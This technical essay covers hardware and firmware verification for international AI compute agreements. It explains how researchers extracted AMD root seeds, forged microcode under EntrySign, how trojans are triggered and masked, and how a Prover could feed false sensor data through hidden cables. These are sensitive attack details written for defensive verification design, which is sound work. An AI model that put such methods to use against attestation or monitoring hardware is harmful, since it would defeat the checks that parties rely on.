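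Reading errors are manageable. A 64-kilobyte ROM has 524,288 bits. If the image software misreads one bit in 10,000, a single sample gives about 52 errors. If inspectors read three chips and take the majority for each bit, they should expect about 0.016 errors, provided the errors are independent. They should compare the result bit by bit with the reviewed code, because a single error would completely change a hash.

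Inspectors can make the chips they don't destroy output their ROM, but a compromised chip could output a clean copy stored elsewhere. They should also trace the wiring that sets where the processor starts, in case it starts from a second, undeclared memory.

Next, the Verifier needs a source other than the vendor for reference measurements, which are the hashes that a compliant device should report. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier and Prover create them together by emulating a compliant start-up on a system that hides each side's secrets, such as the Prover's code, from the other. Both sides would still need to trust that system, which could contain a chip from the same vendor. If the firmware is public, each side can compile it on its own computers and compare the hashes.

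### Intel's Management Engine

Some computers have a second processor that starts before the main one and that the owner can't inspect. A verification system might rely on such a computer to collect or analyse reports.

Intel's Management Engine (ME) is a microcontroller in the chip that connects the processor to external devices, so it can access almost all the computer's data. It keeps working when the main processor is off, as Goryachy (2017) notes in *How To Hack A Turned Off Computer*. It also provides the root of trust for Boot Guard and for Intel's built-in version of a TPM. On a computer that uses this version, a corrupt ME could falsify the record that is supposed to reveal corrupt firmware.

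In 2017 the Russian security company Positive Technologies found an undocumented setting that disables most of Intel's Management Engine (ME). *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode* describes how the company's researchers unpacked Intel's configuration software and noticed a field with the comment "High Assurance Platform (HAP) enable". HAP was a US National Security Agency programme. With the setting on, the ME prepared the hardware and then stopped responding. Five components still ran, including the ROM, which no outsider knew how to read. The researchers inferred the ROM's contents from an early firmware version that seemed to contain the same code.

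The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017) reports that Intel said it added the switch at the request of equipment manufacturers, whose customer was evaluating the HAP programme. The switch was deliberate and undeclared, but it isn't evidence of a backdoor, because it reduces what the ME can do and gives nobody access. It suggests that one well-informed customer saw the ME as a risk.

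A vulnerability in the remote-management software that runs on the ME was rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity in 2017, and nothing in these accounts suggests that Intel planted it. Configuration mistakes can also make the ME vulnerable. Tom's Hardware's *Intel ME's Undocumented Manufacturing Mode Suggests CPU Hacking Risks* reports that Apple shipped laptops with a factory mode still enabled, then fixed this after Positive Technologies told Apple about it. An examiner should therefore compare the settings as well as the code.

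### AMD's security processor

AMD's server processors contain a small separate processor that starts first, creates encryption keys and signs attestation reports. According to Asad and colleagues, a customer must trust that AMD put no backdoor in the silicon, kept its root keys safe, wrote security firmware without exploitable flaws and distributed genuine certificates. The customer must also trust whoever hosts the machine, here perhaps the Prover, not to attack it physically.

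AMD ties the signing key to the firmware version, so that someone who breaks an old version can't sign reports for a newer one. Each chip has a secret root seed in its fuses, and the boot ROM calculates a chain from it:

seed(255) = root seed
seed(v − 1) = hash(seed(v))

Firmware with security version 10 gets only values derived from seed(10). It can calculate seed(9) and all lower seeds, but it can't reverse the hash to get seed(11).

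Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed from AMD's Milan server processors using software alone. They first ran their own code on the security processor by exploiting a boot ROM flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021 without giving technical details. They then found that AMD had stopped software from reading the seed's fuses but not from writing to them. They wrote to other fuses to install their own public key, which let them sign firmware with version number 255 and so obtain the top of the chain. Anyone with a chip's root seed can forge valid reports for any firmware version, including versions that claim to fix the flaw.

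Shen and Qin think AMD either omitted the write protection or left it disabled by default. Both would be ordinary mistakes, and the researchers offer no evidence that AMD acted deliberately. Either way, the Verifier has to treat reports from these processors as forgeable.

### The microcode signature flaw

In February 2025 Google announced that its researchers could make AMD processors accept forged microcode, and it published the details in March. Rizzo, Janke and colleagues, who found the flaw and named it EntrySign, say it let them change how the processor's instructions behave. Google's demonstration made the random-number instruction always return 4 but marked the number as invalid. A forged patch that left out that mark could let an attacker predict the secret number k used to create a signature.

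*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's explanation of a flaw in how AMD processors verify microcode patches. A processor checks a patch by reducing it to a short fingerprint and verifying AMD's signature on that fingerprint. AMD calculated the fingerprint with CMAC, which is safe only while its key is secret. Someone who has the key can construct a different patch with the same fingerprint, and AMD's original signature will also be valid for the new patch. Every chip needs the key to check patches, so extracting it from one chip exposes all the others that share it. AMD had used an example key printed in a NIST publication, and kept it until at least its fourth Zen generation.

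Solar Designer attributes the use of a publicly known key to a misunderstanding of CMAC, noting that such a key would have been harmless with some other functions. The evidence favours a mistake, since an attacker who wanted a private backdoor would be unlikely to choose a key that anyone could look up. MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces AMD's statement that it had received no reports of real attacks.

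The attack requires administrator access, which a Prover has on its own machines. AMD replaced the fingerprint function, and according to its bulletin, attestation reports can confirm the fix. On Milan processors, someone could forge that confirmation using the seed that Shen and Qin extracted.

The repair also created a risk that machines would fall back to older microcode. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) warns that this may happen when a machine with old start-up firmware and an old Linux kernel tries to load a new patch. Newer kernels handle this case, and Linux now accepts only patches whose hashes are on its own list. The list gives an honest owner a useful second check, but a Prover that controls the operating system can remove it.

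### Choosing the update rules

The simplest rule is to allow no updates. All the code then goes into ROM, and inspectors can check it once in the samples. But flaws in ROM can't be patched, and Shen and Qin's attack started with a flaw in a boot ROM. If the parties allow updates, they can combine several protections.

The chip can require signatures from both the Prover and the Verifier before it accepts new firmware, so the vendor can't change the chip on its own, as vendors usually can. The code that enforces this rule has to be in ROM, because an update could delete it if it were in the updatable firmware.

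If the source code is public and builds are reproducible, anyone who compiles the source with the same tools gets an identical file, so both sides can confirm that the signed update matches the code they reviewed. Publishing the code also brings in more reviewers. After AMD published part of its security firmware in 2023, a researcher found typing errors and missing input checks.

A public log lists the hash of every release, and the chip refuses firmware without proof that its hash is on the list. This makes it hard to send a special version to one target. In 2019 the security company Kaspersky reported that attackers had distributed a backdoored ASUS update program, signed with ASUS's own certificates, whose main payload targeted about 600 specific machines. If the log stores its hashes as a binary tree, the proof for one entry in a million needs only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

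Rollback protection stops the Prover from reinstalling an old version with a known flaw. A chip can burn a fuse with each security release and refuse anything older. It can also derive its signing key from the firmware's contents, so altered firmware gets a different key. Shen and Qin note that AMD could then no longer prove older versions on purpose or issue several releases under one version number.

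Key revocation deals with stolen keys. Baker and colleagues also consider it a necessary safeguard against an untrusted designer. Revocation requires the chip to have spare keys from the start. In 2023 criminals published keys stolen from the computer maker MSI, reportedly including Boot Guard keys, whose fingerprint the maker burns permanently into each machine.

| Protection | Cost | Attack it leaves open |
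|---|---|---|
| All code in ROM | A bug means replacing every chip | Exploiting a flaw that reviewers missed |
| Signatures from both sides | Either side can block an urgent repair | A flaw in the signature check, or a backdoor that one side's reviewers miss |
| Public source and reproducible builds | The vendor gives up secrets, and engineers must fix every tool and setting | A backdoor in the source or in a compiler that everyone uses |
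| Public log | Someone has to run it and watch it | A bad release that is in the log, or a false copy of the log shown to an isolated chip |
| Rollback protection | Limited fuses, and no return from a faulty update | Any flaw in the newest version, or in the circuit that protects the fuses |
| Key revocation | Spare keys, and a procedure for replacing them | Use of a stolen key before the chip learns of the theft, or revocation as a kill switch |

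The Prover could keep a revocation notice from reaching an isolated chip. The Verifier can still stop accepting that chip's reports, so the agreement should specify what happens to a chip whose keys are no longer valid.

A sensible design for a verification chip is a very small ROM that checks both sides' signatures, with everything else updatable under the remaining rules. Each update should get a new review before either side signs it, and the parties should agree on a deadline for urgent repairs so that neither can stall.

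### What a compromised update looks like

If a Prover installs altered firmware without a valid signature, secure boot blocks it as long as the first program the chip runs is intact. If secure boot is off, the measurement changes and an unknown hash appears in the measurement log. An update that the vendor secretly signed for one chip passes the signature check, but its hash won't be in the public log. Inspectors should treat any unknown hash as a breach until the vendor produces source code that compiles to it.

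A backdoor in an official release passes the signature, log and rebuild checks. Inspectors can find it only by reading the changes since the last approved version, starting with the code for counters, keys, random numbers and the update procedure. A changed constant deserves as much attention as new code, as the Juniper case showed.

If the first program is corrupt, the measurements look clean but don't match the stored firmware. Inspectors can connect their own reader to an external memory chip and copy its contents without running any of the device's code. They should compare the whole copy with the approved version, including settings and supposedly empty space. If they find an implant, they should replace the memory chip, because Butterworth and colleagues' second implant survived an ordinary reinstallation.

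Inspectors should request attestation and test the running device before they disconnect it and read the memory. A microcode patch disappears when the power goes off, and so does any malicious code that exists only in working memory. A Prover that reports a sudden power failure just before a visit may have erased the only evidence.

Stealing a chip's root seed may leave evidence on the chip, though not in reports forged with the seed. Shen and Qin's second method recovers the seed by trial writes to its fuses and leaves all of them set, so the chip can no longer derive the key that AMD certified. An inspector at the machine could detect this by installing clean firmware and requesting a new signature, which wouldn't match the certificate. Shen and Qin's other method leaves the seed intact but writes a foreign key into fuses that are otherwise unused.

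Firmware could be clean at every inspection and corrupt in between. Baker and colleagues suggest a hardware counter that advances on every clock tick while the chip lacks properly signed firmware and can never decrease. They also suggest sending attestation requests at random times with short deadlines. The counter would catch unsigned code that ran even briefly between inspections, but not malicious firmware that carried all the required signatures.

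## Making the chip small and simple enough to check

Examiners can read all of a small chip's source code, rebuild its circuit from images and review every line of its firmware, but they can't do any of this completely for an AI processor. States that commission a verification chip can limit its functions in advance, which also limits how much there is to examine.

Engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for all the hardware and software that must be correct for a security claim to hold. Suppose a chip measures a cluster's electricity use and signs a total every hour. The claim that the total is correct depends on the sensor, the converter that turns the sensor's voltage into a number, the adder, the start-up code, and the circuits that store the key and sign. The designers can move most other jobs out of the chip:

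- The Prover stores the reports on ordinary disks. Each report contains a hash of the previous one, so the chip has to remember only 32 bytes, and a deleted or altered report breaks the chain.
- The Prover's own equipment carries the reports to the Verifier. It can delay or lose a report but can't forge one.
- The Verifier sends a fresh random number each hour, which the chip includes in its report. This shows that the report isn't an old one, even if the chip has no calendar.
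- The Verifier's computers compare the totals with the agreed limit, so the parties can change the limit without changing the chip.

The agreement would have to treat a missing report as a possible violation, because otherwise the Prover could lose the inconvenient ones.

### What each simplification costs

| Design choice | What it makes easier | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed function | Reviewers can specify every correct output and prove properties of the whole circuit | No analysis on the chip, and a new kind of measurement needs a new chip |
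| Few gates | Reading the design, testing for triggers and noticing extra power use | Slow signing, and little room for protection against power analysis |
| Older process with larger features | Imaging, and finding a foundry that each side accepts | Lower speed, and easier probing by the Prover |
| No radio | The Prover can monitor every output at one cable | Reports depend on the Prover's equipment or on an inspector's visit |
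| No spare memory | A trojan has fewer places to keep a count or stolen data | No room for a long log or for repairs to the firmware |
| Public design | Outside reviewers can look for flaws, and no vendor controls the reference | Attackers can study the design too |
| Standard cells that look different | Images can reveal a swapped cell | A tiny increase in area and power |
| Separate device | The parties can choose its supply chain and replace it cheaply | It sees the AI chip only from outside |

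The older process saves inspectors a lot of time because they can photograph its larger features at lower resolution. With pixels 50 nanometres wide instead of 5, an electron microscope would photograph one layer of a 4-square-millimetre chip in about half an hour instead of two days. But larger features also make it easier for a Prover to open the chip, touch a wire with a probe and read the key. To guard against this, designers often cover a chip with a mesh of fine wires and add a circuit that erases the key if someone cuts the mesh. Inspectors then have to check the mesh and the circuit too.

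A small chip also does fewer things at once, so less other activity masks the power signal from its signing circuit. Hiding that signal takes extra circuitry, which can make a cipher more than twice as large. The designers therefore shouldn't simply aim for the fewest gates. They should also give each chip its own key, so that a Prover who extracts one key can forge only that chip's reports.

A public design can still be large. Ansari reports that other researchers recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source security designs, for a processor that would guard an AI chip. Both contain a general-purpose processor, so they take far longer to review than a circuit that only counts and signs. But their openness does attract scrutiny. One expert told Baker and colleagues about a hardware security laboratory that does "90%" of its attack testing on open-source systems, because they are easier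 to study and their developers are more willing to fix them.

Many of the security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed favoured putting security functions in a dedicated module, whereas Nvidia's AI chips use a processor that also does other work. But dedicated modules also have a poor record. One expert said that researchers had broken the security of every one they had obtained. Those products were mostly closed and did more than a verification chip needs to. A simpler circuit would have fewer places for a flaw, but it would still need to be examined.

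### A warhead detector built around a 1970s processor

Arms-control researchers have already taken this strategy much further. A treaty might require inspectors to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead before its owner dismantles it. Measuring the warhead's radiation can confirm this, but it would also reveal secrets about the design. Since about 1990, laboratories have worked on "information barriers", devices that measure the radiation and display only a pass or a fail. The host must be sure that the device doesn't leak the measurement, and the inspector must be sure that the host hasn't rigged the result.

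*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that thirty years of work had produced no device that satisfied both sides. Most projects aimed for simplicity but used complex parts. One American system ran Windows XP, and Kütt and Glaser's earlier prototype ran Linux on an 866-megahertz chip.

They built the next one around the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor they took from an Apple IIe home computer. It has 4,237 transistors and runs at 1 megahertz. They argue that such a slow machine leaves little room for hidden software, and that no manufacturer in the 1970s would have planted a trojan to defeat a device that nobody had yet specified.

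The 6502's design is publicly known, which I think is an even better reason to use it. Hobbyists have photographed the chip and worked out its complete circuit, and another project built a working copy from individual transistors. An inspector would therefore have a reference that neither government supplied.

In the prototype, a crystal converts each gamma ray into a pulse of light, and other parts turn the pulse into a number that depends on the ray's energy. The processor sorts 262,144 pulses into 256 energy channels, which takes two to three minutes. It calibrates itself with a known peak from thorium welding rods wrapped around the crystal, then merges the channels into 12 bins and compares them with a template, a stored measurement of a trusted item:

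χ² = sum of (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Mᵢ is the measured count in bin i, and Tᵢ is the template's count. If the template has 10,000 counts in a bin, a measured count of 10,100 adds 1 to the total, and a measured count of 10,800 adds 64. Random counting noise alone should give a total of about 11 across all 12 bins.

Kütt and Glaser tested the device with small radioactive sources. A cobalt-60 source stood in for a genuine warhead, and the same source with a little caesium-137 added stood in for a fake. They measured each 150 times, and the χ² values were clearly separate. The pass mark, which they set arbitrarily at 100, lay between the two groups. The whole program took about 4,000 bytes and needed less than 1,500 bytes of additional memory.

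This shows that a very simple computer can do the job, but not yet that the device is secure. The researchers seem to have made the template by averaging the same 150 genuine measurements they then compared with it. Real warheads of one type may also differ more than repeated measurements of one source do. The researchers left checking the processor to future work, and suggested X-ray microscopy or proof of the chip's age. Companies still make the 6502, so an attacker could build a new one with a trojan and print an old date on it. Proof of the processor's age also doesn't automatically cover the other parts. The converter between the crystal and the processor could supply a false spectrum even if the processor worked correctly.

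A verification chip for AI should copy the warhead device's small scale but not its 6502 processor. The warhead device shows its result to people standing beside it, so it doesn't need a signing key. A verification chip has to work for months in the Prover's building and sign its reports. By a rough calculation, a 6502 would need a few minutes to compute one elliptic-curve signature. That may be acceptable for hourly reports, but the 6502 has no protected memory for the key.

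### Keeping a trojan from recognising its trigger

Designers can also add circuits that make an undetected trojan less likely to activate. Adam Waksman and Simha Sethumadhavan, two of FANCI's creators, proposed several. One trusted designer adds them last, when nobody else can change the design.

Brief power cuts work against time bombs. Engineers first test that a unit works correctly for a fixed period, for example 10 million clock cycles. In use, an added circuit repeatedly cuts the unit's power so that it never runs longer than that without a reset. A 40-bit counter needs about a trillion cycles to fill, so each cut resets it to zero long before then. The unit's working data has to be saved outside the unit before each cut. A trojan could store its count in that data, but this would make the data wrong, and a careful tester should notice.

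This is harder to apply to a verification chip, whose running total and report number are legitimate data that also show how much time has passed. One solution would be to give the signing circuit only a hash of each report. If the report includes random numbers from both sides, nobody can predict the hash, so a trojan in the signing circuit can't use it as a clock. The circuit that computes the hash would still receive the report number, but it wouldn't have the key, and the Verifier can check its output by recomputing the hash.

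Scrambling the inputs works against a trojan triggered by a particular value. If a unit only stores or moves data, the added circuit can combine each value with a random number on the way in and remove the random number on the way out. Some calculations also work on scrambled inputs. To square 7, for example, the chip multiplies it by a random number, such as 3, and sends 21 to the squaring circuit. The circuit returns 441, which the chip divides by 3² to get 49. The squaring circuit never receives the 7 that would trigger the trojan. RSA signatures can be computed the same way, so the signing circuit need not receive the real message.

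Some triggers need several inputs in the right order. The trigger in *TroPUF*, for example, needed three challenges. The added circuit can disrupt these sequences by reordering inputs where this doesn't affect the result, or by inserting random dummy inputs between them.

Waksman and Sethumadhavan's prototype, a small microcontroller with all these protections, needed less than 8% more silicon. They couldn't scramble the inputs to its adder, so they used two adders and compared the results. The scrambling doesn't need a perfect source of random numbers. They built a trojan that worked out the random sequence, but its 22-fold area overhead was large enough that reviewers should notice it.

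These protections don't affect trojans that are always active or that respond to temperature or voltage. They also assume that the foundry builds the added circuits correctly, so inspectors should look for those circuits in images of sample chips. If the vendor is under government orders, it has no trusted designer to add the protections, so the two sides would have to choose one together or each add a scrambler of its own.

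### A small checker beside a larger processor

If a device needs a processor too complex to inspect fully, a small circuit can monitor the processor. Palumbo and Salvador (2025), in *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules*, placed a checker between a processor and the memory that holds its program. When someone installs the program, the checker stores a few check bits for each instruction. Each time the processor fetches an instruction, the checker recalculates the bits and raises an alarm if they don't match.

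The researchers tested the checker on an FPGA with a small open-source processor and five programs. It used 72 of the FPGA's basic logic elements, compared with 15,314 for the processor, and didn't slow the processor down. For each test, they imitated a trojan 10,000 times by making random changes. Single versions of the check missed up to about 3% of these changes on average, but the researchers report that a combination of two caught them all.

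A deliberate attack is a harder test than random changes. The combined checker stores 22 check bits for each 32-bit instruction, so on average at least 1,024 instructions share the same bits. The formula isn't secret, so an attacker could search for a harmful instruction whose check bits match. A checksum with a secret key would prevent this but would need a larger circuit. The researchers also assume that only the supplier of a purchased block is dishonest, and that the design team and the foundry can be trusted. Under an agreement, the checker should come from a different source than the processor.

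### Splitting the key and comparing the answers

If the parties can't find one chip that both trust, they can use several. In Myst, the backdoor-tolerant system that Mavroudis and colleagues built with 120 commercial security chips, a group of chips creates a key that none of them ever holds:

1. Each chip picks a random number, its share, and multiplies the public point G by it.
2. Each chip sends the others a hash of the resulting point.
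3. Once all the hashes have arrived, the chips reveal their points and check them against the hashes.
4. The sum of the points is the group's public key. The private key is the sum of the shares, which no chip calculates.

In a toy version with arithmetic modulo 23, three chips pick the shares 5, 9 and 21. The private key is their sum, 35, which is 12 modulo 23. If the first two chips collude, their shares reveal only that the key is 14 plus an unknown number, so all 23 keys remain possible.

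The hashes prevent one chip from choosing the key. Without them, a corrupted chip could wait for the points Y₁ and Y₂, pick its own number z and announce z·G − Y₁ − Y₂ as its point. The sum would then be z·G, and the attacker would know the private key, z.

The chips sign jointly using a scheme called Schnorr signatures. Mavroudis and colleagues report a computational overhead of less than 1% for signing and decryption. Hardware cost rises in proportion to the number of chips in a group.

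The controller that passes messages between Myst's chips does not need to be trusted, because the chips sign their messages and encrypt the confidential ones. But Myst does assume that the software is free of backdoors and that an honest operator chooses chips from suppliers who won't collude. An agreement has no such operator, so each side would have to choose at least one chip in every group. The two sides would also have to review the software together, because a flaw in it would be in every chip that runs it. A corrupted chip can still stop its group from signing by not doing its part. Myst can pass a key from one group to another, so the parties could keep a second group ready.

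Splitting the key protects it from theft, but it doesn't stop a group from signing a false total. An attacker who takes over an authorised computer can still make Myst sign what Mavroudis and colleagues call "bogus statements". Comparing the totals from rival makers' chips can expose a false total. The totals should be identical if the chips receive the same digital readings, but small differences are normal if each chip has its own sensor. Two meters that are each accurate to 1% can differ by 2%, so a trojan that took 1% off every reading would probably go unnoticed.

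### Attaching simple devices to AI chips

Baker and colleagues propose separate devices, kept as simple as possible, that all parties build to the same open design, to avoid the worst problems of built-in verification features. A state that hid a flaw in the shared design would then have the same flaw in its own data centres.

The simplest devices suit this approach well. Power meters and devices that limit how much data leaves a group of chips need few parts. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 AI chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry the text that an AI model writes for its users, but not the updates that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Limiting data this way probably needs only minor changes to existing equipment, and the Verifier doesn't have to see any code.

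Suppose the 128 chips produce 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, at 4 bytes each. The link then needs to carry 400 kilobytes a second. A training update for a model with 100 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, is 200 gigabytes and would take almost six days to send at that rate. If the Prover could compress the update a thousandfold, sending it would take about eight minutes, so the limit on the link's speed would have to allow for advances in compression.

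A network tap is much harder to keep small. An H100 can exchange about 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbours. A small chip that reads 64 bits at a time at 100 megahertz handles 0.8 gigabytes a second, less than a thousandth of that. Even if the tap kept only a random sample, the part that takes the sample would still have to connect to the fast link, which requires an advanced chip. According to Baker and colleagues, tapping all the traffic between AI chips would also require redesigning equipment that is proprietary or sits in the same package as the AI chip. Taps further from the AI chips are easier to install but miss much of the traffic.

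Another option is the secure processor beside the AI chip, which would sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure and handle all the chip's traffic. Ansari considers this easier to protect than thousands of blocks spread over a chip, but notes that it creates a single point of failure. The published proposals don't include an estimate of how much it would slow the AI chip down. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version could probably be ready to add to existing chips after less than two years of design and testing.

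The number of devices is another problem. Baker and colleagues say that precise verification may need a tap or sensor for every AI chip, and cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Checking the devices is easier than making and installing them. If each took a minute to test, about 46 test stations could get through 2 million in a month. If 2,000 of those contained a trojan, inspectors would have to take apart about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one, which is affordable if the devices are cheap. One sensor per server rack would need far fewer devices but leave a larger margin of error.

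Measurement error matters more as data centres grow. If the measurements are accurate to within 5%, an operator could hide the work of 500 AI chips in a cluster of 10,000, or of 5,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000, which is enough for a large-scale violation.

A small device also can't analyse what it records. To check a declared training run, the Verifier may have to repeat randomly chosen parts of it on powerful chips. Baker and colleagues propose "trusted clusters" for this work. The Verifier would supply and guard the computers, while the Prover would control the room around them, block radio signals, watch the operators and limit what information leaves.

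If the trusted cluster uses the same model of AI chip as the Prover, its chips could contain the same backdoor. The Verifier could ask the Prover to convert its code for another maker's chips and compare the results. But the results would match exactly only if the program always gives the same output, and AI programs often don't, so a small falsification could pass as a rounding difference. The Verifier could also simulate the Prover's chip on trusted hardware, but one expert estimated the overhead at about 10,000 times, so this is practical only for very short tests.

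### When an honest chip gets false data

Even a chip with no trojan or backdoor can sign only the readings it gets from its sensors. The Prover could run a hidden cable alongside the one that the power meter monitors and send a quarter of the current through the hidden cable. The meter would measure its own cable accurately and the signature would be valid, but the reported total would be 25% too low. The Prover wouldn't need a trojan to do this, and examining the chip wouldn't reveal the cable.

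The best protection against this is a second measurement that the same trick doesn't affect. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, so inspectors can compare the chips' totals with the supply to the building and with the heat the cooling system removes. They can also plug in a heater of known power beside the AI chips at a time they choose. With the hidden cable in place, the total would rise by only three-quarters of the heater's power. The sensor, the converter and the signing chip should share one sealed housing, so the Prover can't replace the readings before they are signed.

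Even an accurate power total can be misleading if the vendor has understated the AI chips' efficiency. A chip that does twice as many calculations per unit of electricity as specified would let the Prover do twice the declared work. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with known ones, or scanning a sample to count its calculating circuits and measuring its clock speed from its electromagnetic emissions. The untrusted AI chip therefore needs some examination, but only enough to establish how fast it can work.

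The Prover could play a recording of an earlier, permitted training run past a network tap while its chips did something else. An agreement could require the order of the training data to depend on a random number the Verifier issues at the start of each run, so an old recording wouldn't match. The Prover could also encrypt the traffic. Baker and colleagues point out that taps are useful only if the data is unencrypted or the Prover shares the key, which could weaken the Prover's own security.

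The Verifier can also check the Prover's accounts against each other. Besides excess power use, Baker and colleagues list two signs of hidden work: declared work that seems to run unnecessarily slowly, and emissions that don't fit the program. A Prover that feeds false data to one device then has to feed matching false data to the others, which is harder if the devices measure different things and come from different suppliers.

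Some of these tricks are easier to find by inspecting the building. Nuclear inspectors compare facilities with their declared plans, sometimes during construction, to rule out hidden rooms and pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI data centres. Inspectors could record the route of every power and data cable before the walls close, then on later visits ask for an explanation of any cable not in that record.
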